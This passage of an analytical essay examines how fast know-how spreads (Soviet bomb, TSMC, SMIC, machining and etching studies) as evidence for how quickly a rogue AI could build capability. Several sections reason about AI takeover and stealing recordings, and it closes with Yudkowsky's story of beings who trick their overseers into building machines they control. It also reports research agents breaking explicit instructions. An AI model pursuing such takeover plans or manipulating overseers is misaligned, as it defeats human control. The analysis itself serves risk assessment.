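Intel made a policy of copying details that it did not understand. It adopted a method called "Copy Exactly" across its chip factories in the 1990s. Engineers perfected a manufacturing process at one site, and other sites then copied everything that might affect the result, including the machines, their settings and the layout of pipes. Engineers could depart from the original only if copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. They also compared measurements from the new site with those from the original and looked for the cause of any differences.

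Before Copy Exactly, factories that received a new process made what looked like sensible improvements, and often took a long time to reach the original yield. Copy Exactly avoided much of this delay. It shows that an organisation can move know-how without anybody putting it into words, as long as the people copying it have three things an outsider would usually lack: full access to a working factory, the ability to buy the same machines, and contact with the engineers who developed the process.

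TSMC had all of them when it built its first advanced factory in Arizona. Construction began in 2021, and TSMC planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production to 2025 because the company could not find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment. He said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. TSMC also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training that often lasted a year or more. In 2024, about half of the roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

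The factory started volume production in the last quarter of 2024, earlier than Liu's revised date. Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at similar factories in Taiwan. In January 2025, C.C. Wei told investors only that they were "comparable". Neither man gave the actual yield. Wei's statement is safer to rely on because it was the company's formal account of volume production, while Cassidy was speaking about earlier trial runs.

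TSMC appears to have reproduced its yield in Arizona, but not Taiwan's low costs. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had estimated that making chips in the United States would cost 50% more than in Taiwan. In July 2025, Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said her company would pay between 5% and 20% more for chips from Arizona. That is the increase in the customer's price, and TSMC's own extra costs could be higher. TSMC expected its new overseas factories to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points a year at first, but that figure includes factories in other countries.

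This weakens the claim that the know-how is tied to one place. But it does little to show that TSMC's rivals could get the know-how, because TSMC used its own staff to move a process it had already run in Taiwan for years.

### Engineers who changed employers

Hiring the people who have the know-how is often a rival's best chance of getting it. Liang Mong-song was a senior research manager at TSMC until 2009. He then taught in South Korea at a university with ties to Samsung, and officially joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him for passing on its secrets, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. An analysis that TSMC commissioned found that Samsung's manufacturing processes had become increasingly similar to TSMC's.

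In early 2015, Samsung began large-scale production of 14-nanometre chips, a few months before TSMC produced its equivalent. (These names label generations of manufacturing processes, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and no longer measure any part of a chip.) Samsung was already one of the world's most capable chip-makers, so Liang may have helped it choose the right approach without teaching it much. TSMC also had an interest in blaming him for a competitor's success.

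In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry, which was several generations behind. By the end of 2019 SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips. In a December 2020 resignation letter, which he did not act on, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nanometres to 7 in three years, which he thought would have taken an ordinary company at least ten. The claim was self-serving, but in 2022 outside analysts examined a chip and concluded that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process.

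SMIC had more to draw on than one man's knowledge of TSMC. He brought colleagues with him, SMIC already employed thousands of experienced people, and it could buy most of the machines it needed from the same foreign suppliers as other chipmakers. But the case still counts against a strong form of the barrier view. If a few people who know which approaches work can save a competent organisation several years, an attacker does not need the know-how of every employee.

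### Photographs of a 2-nanometre process

In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced a former TSMC engineer, Chen Li-ming, to ten years in prison for obtaining secrets about the company's newest, 2-nanometre process. Chen had gone to work for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making equipment. The judge said he used his relationships with former colleagues to get the material, which he photographed and copied, according to Courthouse News' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. Three TSMC employees received sentences of two to six years.

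The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine (Taipei Times, 2026). This was the first case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act, and the defendants could still appeal.

The court found that Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron win an order to supply machines for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Tokyo Electron does not make such chips for customers. The photographs would have been useful to it because its engineers already knew how to build the machines and needed to learn what TSMC required of them. The case shows that secrets can leave TSMC through friendships and photographs. People have sometimes cited the theft as though 2-nanometre manufacturing itself had leaked, which goes further than the court's findings. The verdict does not settle whether a competitor could have set up a production line from the same photographs.

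### A Chinese lithography machine

China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine using former ASML engineers, old equipment and a very large organisation. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) reported that a team of these engineers had nonetheless built a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype, finished in early 2025, filled nearly a whole factory floor.

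Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reports that the engineers worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, was coordinating thousands of engineers at companies and state research institutes. At the time of the Reuters report, the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, according to Asia Times. A prototype that produces the right light is still a long way from a machine that a factory can run all day.

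If China meets even the later date, it will probably have done the job faster than ASML did. That would count against any estimate that treats ASML's development time as a minimum, as Ng's estimate of the silicon leash may do. But the Chinese team depended on parts made by ASML and its suppliers, and anyone who took over the world in a way that wrecked those companies would lose this shortcut.

### Documents, people and proof that it works

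In these cases, nobody made a quick copy from documents alone. But the Soviet Union did succeed with documents and no help from experienced designers, so personal contact was not strictly necessary. Dennis aptly calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a "show stopper". Learners with enough time, money and skilled staff could replace personal contact with experiments.

A few experienced people helped most when they joined an organisation that already had most of the skills. Liang had 2,000 engineers to work with at SMIC, whereas Britain, with 20 veterans of Los Alamos, had to build much of its industry from nothing. Once a technology was known to be possible, governments were more willing to pay for it and engineers knew which methods to try, but the engineers still had to do much of the practical work.

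This evidence has a bias that is hard to correct, because historians and sociologists write about cases in which copying was surprisingly difficult. An engineer who reads a manual and gets a machine working the same afternoon does not appear in a study of tacit knowledge. Failures can also go unrecorded, especially in secret programmes. The cases are good evidence that missing know-how often causes delays of years, but they do not show the average delay.

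Delay is useful only if other people notice the attempt and can stop it. Outsiders had time to intercept Iraq's purchases and, in Israel's case, to bomb its reactor, but the United States and its allies did not stop the Soviet, Chinese or Pakistani bombs. Ball's argument against takeover depends on people stopping an AI in time, and the last three cases show that people can fail to do so.

### What human learners cannot show about an AI

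Each of these delays includes both time people spent learning and time anyone would have needed to build, produce and test things. An AI might shorten the learning a great deal and the rest very little. A hypothetical four-year programme might consist of one year of learning followed by three years of construction and testing. An AI that learns ten times as fast would finish it in 3.1 years. If the programme instead had three years of learning and one of construction and testing, the AI would finish in 1.3 years. The histories seldom separate the two kinds of time, so we cannot tell from them which figure is closer.

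An AI that had read all of Los Alamos's papers might have found connections that Khariton's small, trusted group missed. But it could not have read about the impurity in Fogbank, because nobody had recorded it. The AI would have had to infer the impurity from old samples and purchasing records, if these survived, or find it by trial and error. The cases do not show how much of the missing knowledge was unrecorded and how much a better reader could have found in the documents.

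An AI would face some difficulties that the Soviet bomb project did not. The engineers who received Fuchs's description already had the manual skills to work with metals and explosives. Khariton could ask the state for hundreds of colleagues, a closed town and a supply of plutonium. Without such backing, a rogue AI might fare worse than these states even if it learned much faster than their scientists.

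An AI that already works inside an organisation could be copied along with the skills it has learned. TSMC, by contrast, brought half of its Arizona workforce across the Pacific because only its people had all of its know-how. No company or government in these cases could copy its workers' skills in this way, so the cases don't show how fast know-how would spread once AI systems had learned it.

### The cases compared

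| Case | What moved | By what means | How long it took | What people had to work out again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Detailed description of the American design | Espionage, with no exchange of staff | 4 years | Most experiments, the production of plutonium and the engineering |
| British atomic bomb | The design and partial experience of making it | More than 20 Los Alamos veterans | 5 years | How to make many components, and parts of a changed design |
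| Pakistani atomic bomb | Reportedly a tested design and uranium | A gift from China | Several years to master the design | How to make the design work |
| Fogbank | Few records and almost no experienced staff | The same agency, after a break of years | A planned 2 years of practice, then a 1-year delay to the warhead | The production process, including an impurity that nobody had known mattered |
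| Intel's Copy Exactly | A complete manufacturing process | Identical machines and methods, with help from the original engineers | Much faster than earlier transfers | Little, unless the sites' results differed |
| TSMC in Arizona | A process already running in Taiwan | Staff moving in both directions | Over 3 years, including construction | How to build and run the factory with American workers and suppliers |
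| Liang at Samsung | Experience of TSMC's methods | A senior manager changing employers | About 4 years to 14-nanometre production | Unclear, since Samsung already had much of the skill |
| Liang at SMIC | Experience of several generations of chips | Liang, colleagues and over 2,000 engineers | 3 years from 28 to 7 nanometres, by his account | How to make each process work in SMIC's factories |
| 2-nanometre theft | Photographs and copies of TSMC's secrets | Former colleagues | The court case does not give a time for any copy | Unknown, since the aim was to sell equipment to TSMC |
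| Chinese EUV machine | Experience of ASML's designs, and old parts | Former ASML engineers | Prototype in early 2025; target for chips 2028 to 2030 | How to turn a source of EUV light into a machine that makes chips |

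## How much unwritten skill AI systems have learned

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can learn skills that experts have never fully written down, and the results vary with how much of a record the work leaves. A support agent who calms an angry customer in a chat window leaves a transcript, and the company usually knows whether the customer came back with the same problem. A program can learn from thousands of these transcripts even if no agent can explain how they do it. A machinist who uses a fingertip to feel a step of a thousandth of an inch in a surface leaves no comparable record, and a video of the job would not show the step.

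### Tuning an etching machine

The study closest to the work of a chip factory concerns plasma etching, in which an electrically charged gas cuts a pattern into a wafer. Engineers control the process with a recipe of settings for pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at the etching-machine maker Lam Research had people and algorithms compete to find a recipe.

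Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a simulated film. They chose a recipe of 11 settings, and the simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements. All six measurements had to meet the target, and a random recipe had about three chances in 100,000 of succeeding. Because real trials use up wafers and machine time, each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000.

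Six process engineers with PhDs took part. The three with more than seven years' experience spent about half as much as the three beginners to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. They started with no information about etching. Only 13 of their 300 attempts reached the target for less than $105,000. The researchers stopped most of the others at that cost but let one continue, and it cost $739,000.

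People and algorithms did best together. When the expert ran the early trials and then handed over the results and narrower limits for the settings, the best algorithm finished the job for a median total of $52,000. Handing over earlier left the algorithms without enough guidance, and handing over later wasted money because the expert was slow at the final adjustments.

The expert engineer's narrower limits alone made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed. Those limits gave the computer part of the engineer's intuition as a short list of numbers, without anyone having to explain the intuition.

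The rules somewhat favoured the engineers. They usually submitted four recipes at a time, at $1,250 each, while the algorithms submitted one at a time, at $2,000 each. The engineers could also use the pictures, which the algorithms ignored. But the price difference does not explain the whole gap in the $739,000 case, because that money bought more than 350 recipes, while the expert, at $1,250 each, needed only about 84.

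The contest is now mainly of historical interest, because its algorithms started from scratch. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, reported a program that met the same etching targets in five trials. The paper compared this with the contest's figures of 84 trials for a senior engineer and at least 20 for the combined method. Yu Joe Lu worked on both the contest and the 2025 paper.

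Comparing five trials with 84 is unfair, though, because the program had already practised on an emulator, a neural network that imitates the etching machine, and the five trials do not include the emulator's training data. The etching machine used in the trials was also simulated. The result suggests that a company with plenty of data from its own machines could find new recipes quickly, but it gives little reason to think an outsider without that data could.

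### Agents that start with textbooks and keep notes

Language models have some of the background knowledge that the 2023 algorithms lacked. In *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach* (2025), agents built on a language model took 26 steps to find the settings that maximised the yield of a simulated chemical process, while a standard optimiser took 81. The standard optimiser did slightly better on two other goals.

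A more recent test comes from lithography. Light blurs small shapes, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to make the printed shape come out right. The recipe for these distortions can run to tens of thousands of lines, and each new rule may interfere with an old one. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasons behind the rules are scattered across engineers, code and logs. This is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, because the engineers could state it but mostly don't.

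An AI agent was given process manuals, tools for examining the layout and ten trials in a commercial lithography simulator for each of 20 small areas of a chip. After every trial it recorded what it had learned, including the conditions under which a rule seemed to work and any evidence against it. On average, it cut the worst printing error in an area from 20.2 nanometres to 10.5. Bayesian optimisation reduced it only to 19.8, largely because it could adjust existing settings but not invent new local rules.

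The notes helped less than one might expect. A version of the agent that could not revise its stored experience achieved about four-fifths of the improvement on one of the two chip layers and over 90% on the other. Most of the gain seems to have come from the manuals, the tools and the language model's existing knowledge. Li and colleagues ran each case only once, used layouts for an old 45-nanometre process and did not compare the agent with a human engineer. The test shows that an agent can do some of this work, but not that it can match the people who do it at TSMC.

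*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language-model agent that wrote recipes for a real machine to deposit alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. The agent used the laboratory's own records, which were incomplete and partly out of date. At first, the thickness of each repeated pair of layers was off by 20%. The error fell to 2.26% after the agent saw measurements of the result and corrected its recipe, and to 0.79% after a second correction.

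Like the documents stolen for the Soviet bomb, the records were only a starting point, but the agent recovered what was missing in two rounds. However, thickness is easy to correct, because depositing for longer makes a thicker layer. People also made some of the decisions.

AI agents do worse when they have to search widely. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a search for a better catalyst that involved 25 variables and a budget of 160 experiments. A language model focused on a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. A team of experts tried more varied formulations on the same budget and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model. Two runs are too few to show how often experts would outperform the model.

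### What support agents know

The best-known evidence that AI can spread unwritten skill comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant that suggested replies for technical-support agents to use in chats. Its developer had trained it on earlier conversations. The company gave it to agents at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

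The 5,179 agents in the study resolved 14% more problems an hour on average with the assistant. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, but *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, notes that the most skilled and experienced agents gained little. The economists attributed this pattern to the assistant picking up the best agents' habits and passing them on to the others. An agent may never have described how she asks the right question early, but her transcripts contain examples of it.

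The pattern of gains does not prove the economists' explanation, because the assistant also pointed agents to technical documents, and a tool that only found the right page of a manual would help novices most too. But the less skilled agents began to write more like the skilled ones, which fits the economists' explanation better.

A later experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba had less favourable results. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but just as many customers got in touch again within three days. The assistant also disrupted the work of the best agents. It seems to have improved the conversations more than the solutions. Companies can easily record chats and ratings, but they find out only later, if at all, whether the advice fixed the problem.

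These results suggest that AI can copy much of what good human agents do, at least when a company has many thousands of examples. None of them shows AI exceeding the best agents.

### Machining a brass part

Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype rocket-engine parts, has tested language models on a job that leaves far less data. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025), he asked them to plan how to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine, a task most machinists would find routine.

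Most of the models could not describe the part accurately. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's o1-pro missed flat surfaces and holes, or reported holes that did not exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features on about one attempt in four, but its plans were unworkable. For example, it would clamp one end of the part, turn the clamp, and then try to drill a hole in the clamped end, which the clamp would block. OpenAI released o3 a few days later, and Karvonen found it better at recognizing the part's features. But o3 proposed holding 2.2 inches of the part inside a clamp and then trimming the part to two inches, which would put the cut inside the clamp.

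Another of Gemini's mistakes came from not knowing a trick that mentors teach. The part is more than ten times as long as it is wide, so it tends to bend or vibrate under the cutting tool. Gemini suggested supporting the free end, as a textbook might, but the pressure can bow a thin brass rod. Karvonen would start with a much thicker bar and cut it to its final width in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal holds the part steady. This contradicts the usual advice to take several light cuts.

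Karvonen thinks machinists leave knowledge unwritten because writing down every consideration would take too long and showing an apprentice is quicker, not because they are hiding anything. Programmers and lawyers don't write down all their reasoning either, but they produce code and contracts that a model can read, while a machinist produces a piece of metal. Faults in the finished piece may take years to appear, and learning by trial and error can wreck an expensive machine.

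Newer models have done better on a similar test. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, asked models including Claude Opus 4.6 to plan how to make two lathe parts from drawings. He checked each plan on 30 to 50 points, nearly all of which had to be correct for the part to come out right. The models sometimes produced a good plan for the simpler part, but none produced a fully working plan for the harder one.

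All the models noticed when a bar was too short to hold securely, the kind of practical point Karvonen's models missed. They still forgot steps they had got right on other attempts, such as supporting the end of the part. Asking them to check their own work did not raise their scores, even with 20 lines of hints. Andy used different parts and no milling machine, so the two tests cannot be compared to measure how much the models had improved. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models.

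Software can catch some of these errors. In *MillBill* (2026), a language model proposes a machining plan, and a separate program simulates the cuts and reports where the result differs from the design. With this help, an open model running on local computers beat code-writing agents built on frontier models. A geometric check can catch a misplaced hole, but it would not by itself show that a thin rod will bend.

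Machining also leaves more data than Karvonen's comparison suggests. Andy suspects that old hard drives in machine shops hold a huge collection of drawings, along with the programs machinists wrote to make the parts. A model trained on such pairs could learn the trick with the thick bar, because the program would record the single deep cut even if nobody wrote down the reason for it. The data would be harder to gather than web pages because it belongs to thousands of small firms.

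### Skill in the hands

Planning a part takes less physical skill than making one. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, argues that a machine can't learn a physical task from explanation alone and has to practise, like a beginner learning the violin. Polanyi made a similar point about cyclists. Robots can practise, but someone first has to provide the machines, the tasks and a way to tell success from failure.

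Language models have made uneven progress on physical tasks. In Anthropic's original Project Fetch experiment, staff tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, some of them with Claude's help. In June 2026, Anthropic reported on a repeat of the experiment, in which newer models could do much of the work by themselves but still struggled to move the ball precisely. In broader robotics tests, Anthropic found that models were improving most consistently when they could use ready-made controls. When they had to control a robot's movements directly, they seldom completed tasks that involved handling objects. These tests concern general-purpose language models, and robots trained for a particular movement can do much better.

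Princeton AI Lab's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes simulated building tasks that agents must learn by trial and error. Agents built on some of the strongest models available in March 2026 failed the hard ones. The researchers suspect that the agents explored too little, both in what they physically tried and in the ideas they considered. If so, this would be the same weakness as in the search for a catalyst, but in a task that requires no manual work.

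### Research without good judgement

AI research is done on computers and leaves plenty of data, yet agents have failed at an important part of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded what the agents wrote.

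The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix, so even people in the field had underestimated the agents' engineering ability. But the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

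The two agents began with ideas much like the original authors', then abandoned them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never started over, though they had more than half of their model budget left at the end. When automated reviewers criticised the research, the agents added caveats and made smaller claims.

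This missing judgement could be called tacit knowledge. Experienced researchers often know when to believe a negative result and when the experiment was too small to be informative, but they would struggle to write a rule for deciding. Papers rarely describe the ideas that researchers abandoned or how long they kept trying, so finished papers contain few examples of this judgement for a model to learn from.

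The agents also broke explicit instructions about paper length and how much time to spend exploring, failures that had nothing to do with unwritten skill. The automated reviewers had stated many of the graders' main criticisms, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them beside many trivial ones. So the missing judgement was partly deciding which criticisms mattered and partly acting on them.

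Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to abandon an idea. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some members of the core team disclosed that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in similar ways, although this time it spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

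Models may be able to learn the missing judgement. The automated reviewers consistently rejected the agents' drafts, and a reliable reviewer could be used to train a model by rewarding better research decisions. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Young workers and textbook knowledge

Employment figures are indirect evidence of which knowledge AI can replace. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10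 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) suggests that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books more easily than knowledge they gain on the job. It reports that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on documented knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on practice and mentoring. This pattern would be expected if unwritten skill still protected people's jobs, but the paper does not claim to have shown that AI caused either change.

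Remote work could produce a similar pattern. People can do many AI-exposed jobs from home, and beginners may learn less when they work apart from experienced colleagues. Employers would then have a reason to hire fewer beginners even if AI could do none of their work. On this account, tacit knowledge would still matter because working from home makes it harder to pass on, not because AI has failed to learn it.

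Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for remote work. It was also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, which remote work would not obviously explain. Remote work is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, though it could still explain part of it. Google economists blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

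Other results are harder to reconcile with the AI explanation. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some differences between the occupations also predate ChatGPT. According to a brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, most of which came before ChatGPT's release.

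Hiring also depends on what employers think AI can do. A firm might stop recruiting beginners because it expects AI to improve, or keep its senior staff because it has not yet tried to replace them. The payroll data are therefore weaker evidence about AI's skills than tests in which an AI system does the work.

### Records and kinds of knowledge

The table compares the skills by Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge and by what records the work leaves. The kind listed for each skill is approximate, since most skills involve more than one.

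| Skill | Main kinds of tacit knowledge | What the work leaves on record | How AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering support chats | Relational and collective | Full conversations | Helped novices greatly and the best agents little |
| Tuning an etching recipe | Relational | Settings and measurements for every trial | Seldom beat the expert alone in 2023; halved the cost with the expert's early results |
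| Correcting lithography patterns | Relational | Recipes and simulated printing errors | Halved the worst errors, with no human comparison |
| Planning how to machine a part | Relational, some somatic | Drawings and machine programs, mostly held by private firms | Some good plans for a simple part, none for a harder one |
| Handling objects with a robot | Somatic | Little, unless somebody records the movements | Language models seldom completed tasks with direct control |
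| Judging AI research | Relational and collective | Finished papers and code, but few abandoned attempts | Clear rejections for both papers |

The available records of a skill predict how well AI has learned it better than Collins's categories of tacit knowledge do. Collective knowledge should be the hardest kind for a machine to learn. The standard a paper has to meet is collective knowledge, but so is the way a good support agent treats customers, and AI learned that well enough to help novice agents. Records of support conversations show what the agent did at each stage, whereas a paper shows only the end of the process.

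Good records are not enough either. Every experiment in the catalyst search produced a measurement, but human experts still did better than the AI agents. The agents in that search, in Princeton's building tasks and in AI research all struggled to decide what to try when nothing had worked yet, and two of the three groups clearly settled on something too early. Human experts were also most valuable at this stage in the 2023 etching contest. An AI restarting a damaged chip factory would face this difficulty often, but one running a working factory might face it only when something unusual went wrong.

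A fab is a fairly good place for an AI to learn, because its staff and machines already record so much. But TSMC owns its records, and no public study has tested a model trained on them. The etching and lithography results come from simulations that leave out most of what can go wrong in a factory.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, doubts that companies could create the missing records by putting cameras, microphones and sensors everywhere. In the Taipei Times, he points out that delegations travelled to Ford's factories because the blueprints did not contain shop-floor routines. He also argues that workers under surveillance may not share what they know, and that European privacy law is an obstacle to recording everything.

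His objections apply more to recording people than to recording machines. A pump does not behave differently when somebody records its vibrations, and privacy law barely applies to the recording. The law also would not restrain an AI system willing to break it, but such a system could steal only recordings that somebody had already made.

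## How far experiments set the pace

If nobody has recorded a practical technique, an AI system has to discover it, usually by trial and error. Ball thinks this is a basic limit on what intelligence can do. He argues that people learn about the world mainly by testing ideas, in experiments or in new businesses, and that both take time and often money, however clever whoever runs them is. If he is right, even a superintelligence could progress only about as fast as factories and laboratories operate.

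### Rivers on a dry planet

Ball supports this claim with computational irreducibility, an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Some processes have a shortcut. For example, you can use a formula to calculate what a bank deposit will be worth in 50 years from its interest rate, without working out the balance for each year. A computationally irreducible process has no shortcut, so the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all million. Wolfram's standard example is a row of black and white squares. A fixed rule sets each square's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line, but the pattern it produces looks random, and Wolfram thinks there is no way to skip ahead.

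Ball's own example is a dry planet with mountains that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He imagines giving a superintelligent AI a map of the planet and asking exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. He believes no computation could produce the answer before the 50 years had passed, so the AI would have to wait.

This is a stronger claim than irreducibility supports. Even if a process has no shortcut, a fast computer may get through the steps sooner than nature does, which is how forecasters simulate tomorrow's weather today. The rivers are hard to predict mainly because their exact courses depend on details that nobody can measure, such as how loose the soil is on every slope. In a chaotic system, small errors of measurement grow quickly. If an error doubles every *d* days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown from *e* to *E*, the forecast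 lasts

*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days

If the errors in a forecast double every two days, instruments 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A cleverer forecaster with the old instruments might not extend it at all.

But few goals require an exact forecast. Settlers on Ball's planet would want to know roughly which basins will hold water, but his question explicitly rules out a rough answer. If they wanted a river in a particular place, they could dig a channel. An engineer in a chip factory measures the film and adjusts the machine without predicting where each atom will land. Ball acknowledges that people can deal with complex systems in some ways without running into irreducibility.

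An AI trying to take over could also change its plans as events unfolded. So although irreducibility is a good argument against a plan that needs a long chain of exact predictions, it is a weak argument against a plan the AI can correct along the way. Correction still takes time, because the AI has to act and wait to see the result before it can try again.

### An estimate from inside a chip factory

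An engineer who develops AI models at a Samsung chip factory in the United States tried to estimate how much this waiting matters. If AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, he estimated that annual growth in global chip output would rise from about 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%. For advanced chips, it would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%. He expected little further gain from capable humanoid robots, because advanced factories have already automated almost everything except maintenance and repair.

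His main reason is that engineers have to run real wafers through a new process, look at what went wrong and try again, which has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced chips. He doubts that simulation could replace these runs. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, some faults appear only when a factory processes 1,000 wafers a day, and the sensors may miss the crucial signal. There are also delays unrelated to chips, since concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults show up.

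The engineer says his growth figure is "ultimately a guess". All his estimates multiply the present growth rate by 1.2 or 1.3, based on a single guess that AI would make growth 20% to 30% faster over the next two to three years. The decimal places therefore make the estimates look more exact than they are. If he is right, output of advanced chips after three years would be 59% to 65% higher than today, compared with 48% higher at the present growth rate.

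He also says in some places that ASML makes about 65 EUV lithography machines a quarter, and in others that it makes about 65 a year. The yearly figure is right for 2026. ASML's *Financial performance* lists sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for that year at around 65, excluding a newer type that prints finer patterns. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

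ASML's plans are some evidence against the engineer's view that the supply of these machines is hard to expand. ASML intends to add 30% to its capacity in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to over 100 machines a year. It is expanding because its customers want more machines, so some of the earlier slowness probably came from caution about demand rather than the time it takes to grind a mirror. But Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in both years. Some customers already want to place orders for 2030, yet the company is not planning to double its output in a year.

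### Counting the rounds

Simple arithmetic shows where a better mind could save time. Suppose that engineers develop a process in rounds. In each round they run wafers through the factory and then analyse the results, and they cannot start the next round until they have finished. The total time is

rounds × (processing time + analysis time ÷ speed-up)

where the speed-up is how many times faster an AI does the analysis. If the engineers need eight rounds, each with three months of processing and one month of analysis, they take 32 months. The table shows how this changes with faster analysis and fewer rounds.

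| Rounds needed | Analysis at human speed | Analysis 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 months | about 24 months |
| 4 | 16 months | about 12 months |
| 2 | 8 months | about 6 months |
| 1 | 4 months | about 3 months |

Making the analysis 100 times faster saves only a quarter of the total time, while halving the number of rounds saves half, even if the analysis in each round takes as long as before. An AI that did both would finish in about 12 months.

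Faster interpretation speeds up research much more where experiments are short. If a chemical test takes one day and people need ten days to interpret it, eight rounds take 88 days. An AI that interprets results 100 times faster would finish in about nine days. Estimates based on chip factories may therefore understate how much AI could speed up other fields.

Real factories also start new batches before earlier ones finish. Engineers can test a few steps on spare wafers, and they measure wafers throughout the process, so they learn some things within days. The calculation leaves this out, so it probably exaggerates the delay.

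The main dispute is about how many rounds of experiments a more intelligent learner would need. The etching experiments described earlier do little to resolve this, because the experienced engineers and the program that had practised on an emulator had an advantage from what they already knew about etching. Nobody has compared learners with the same knowledge but very different intelligence, which would settle the dispute.

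### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little data. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a single picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By the third, physicists have a good theory of the laws of the universe the pictures come from.

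The senders are slow and not very bright. Over three days of the aliens' time, which is half a billion years for the humans, people learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and read their physics papers. They then trick one of the aliens into mixing some vials, whose contents assemble themselves into tiny machines that the humans control. Yudkowsky means the humans to stand for a superintelligent AI and the aliens to stand for us.

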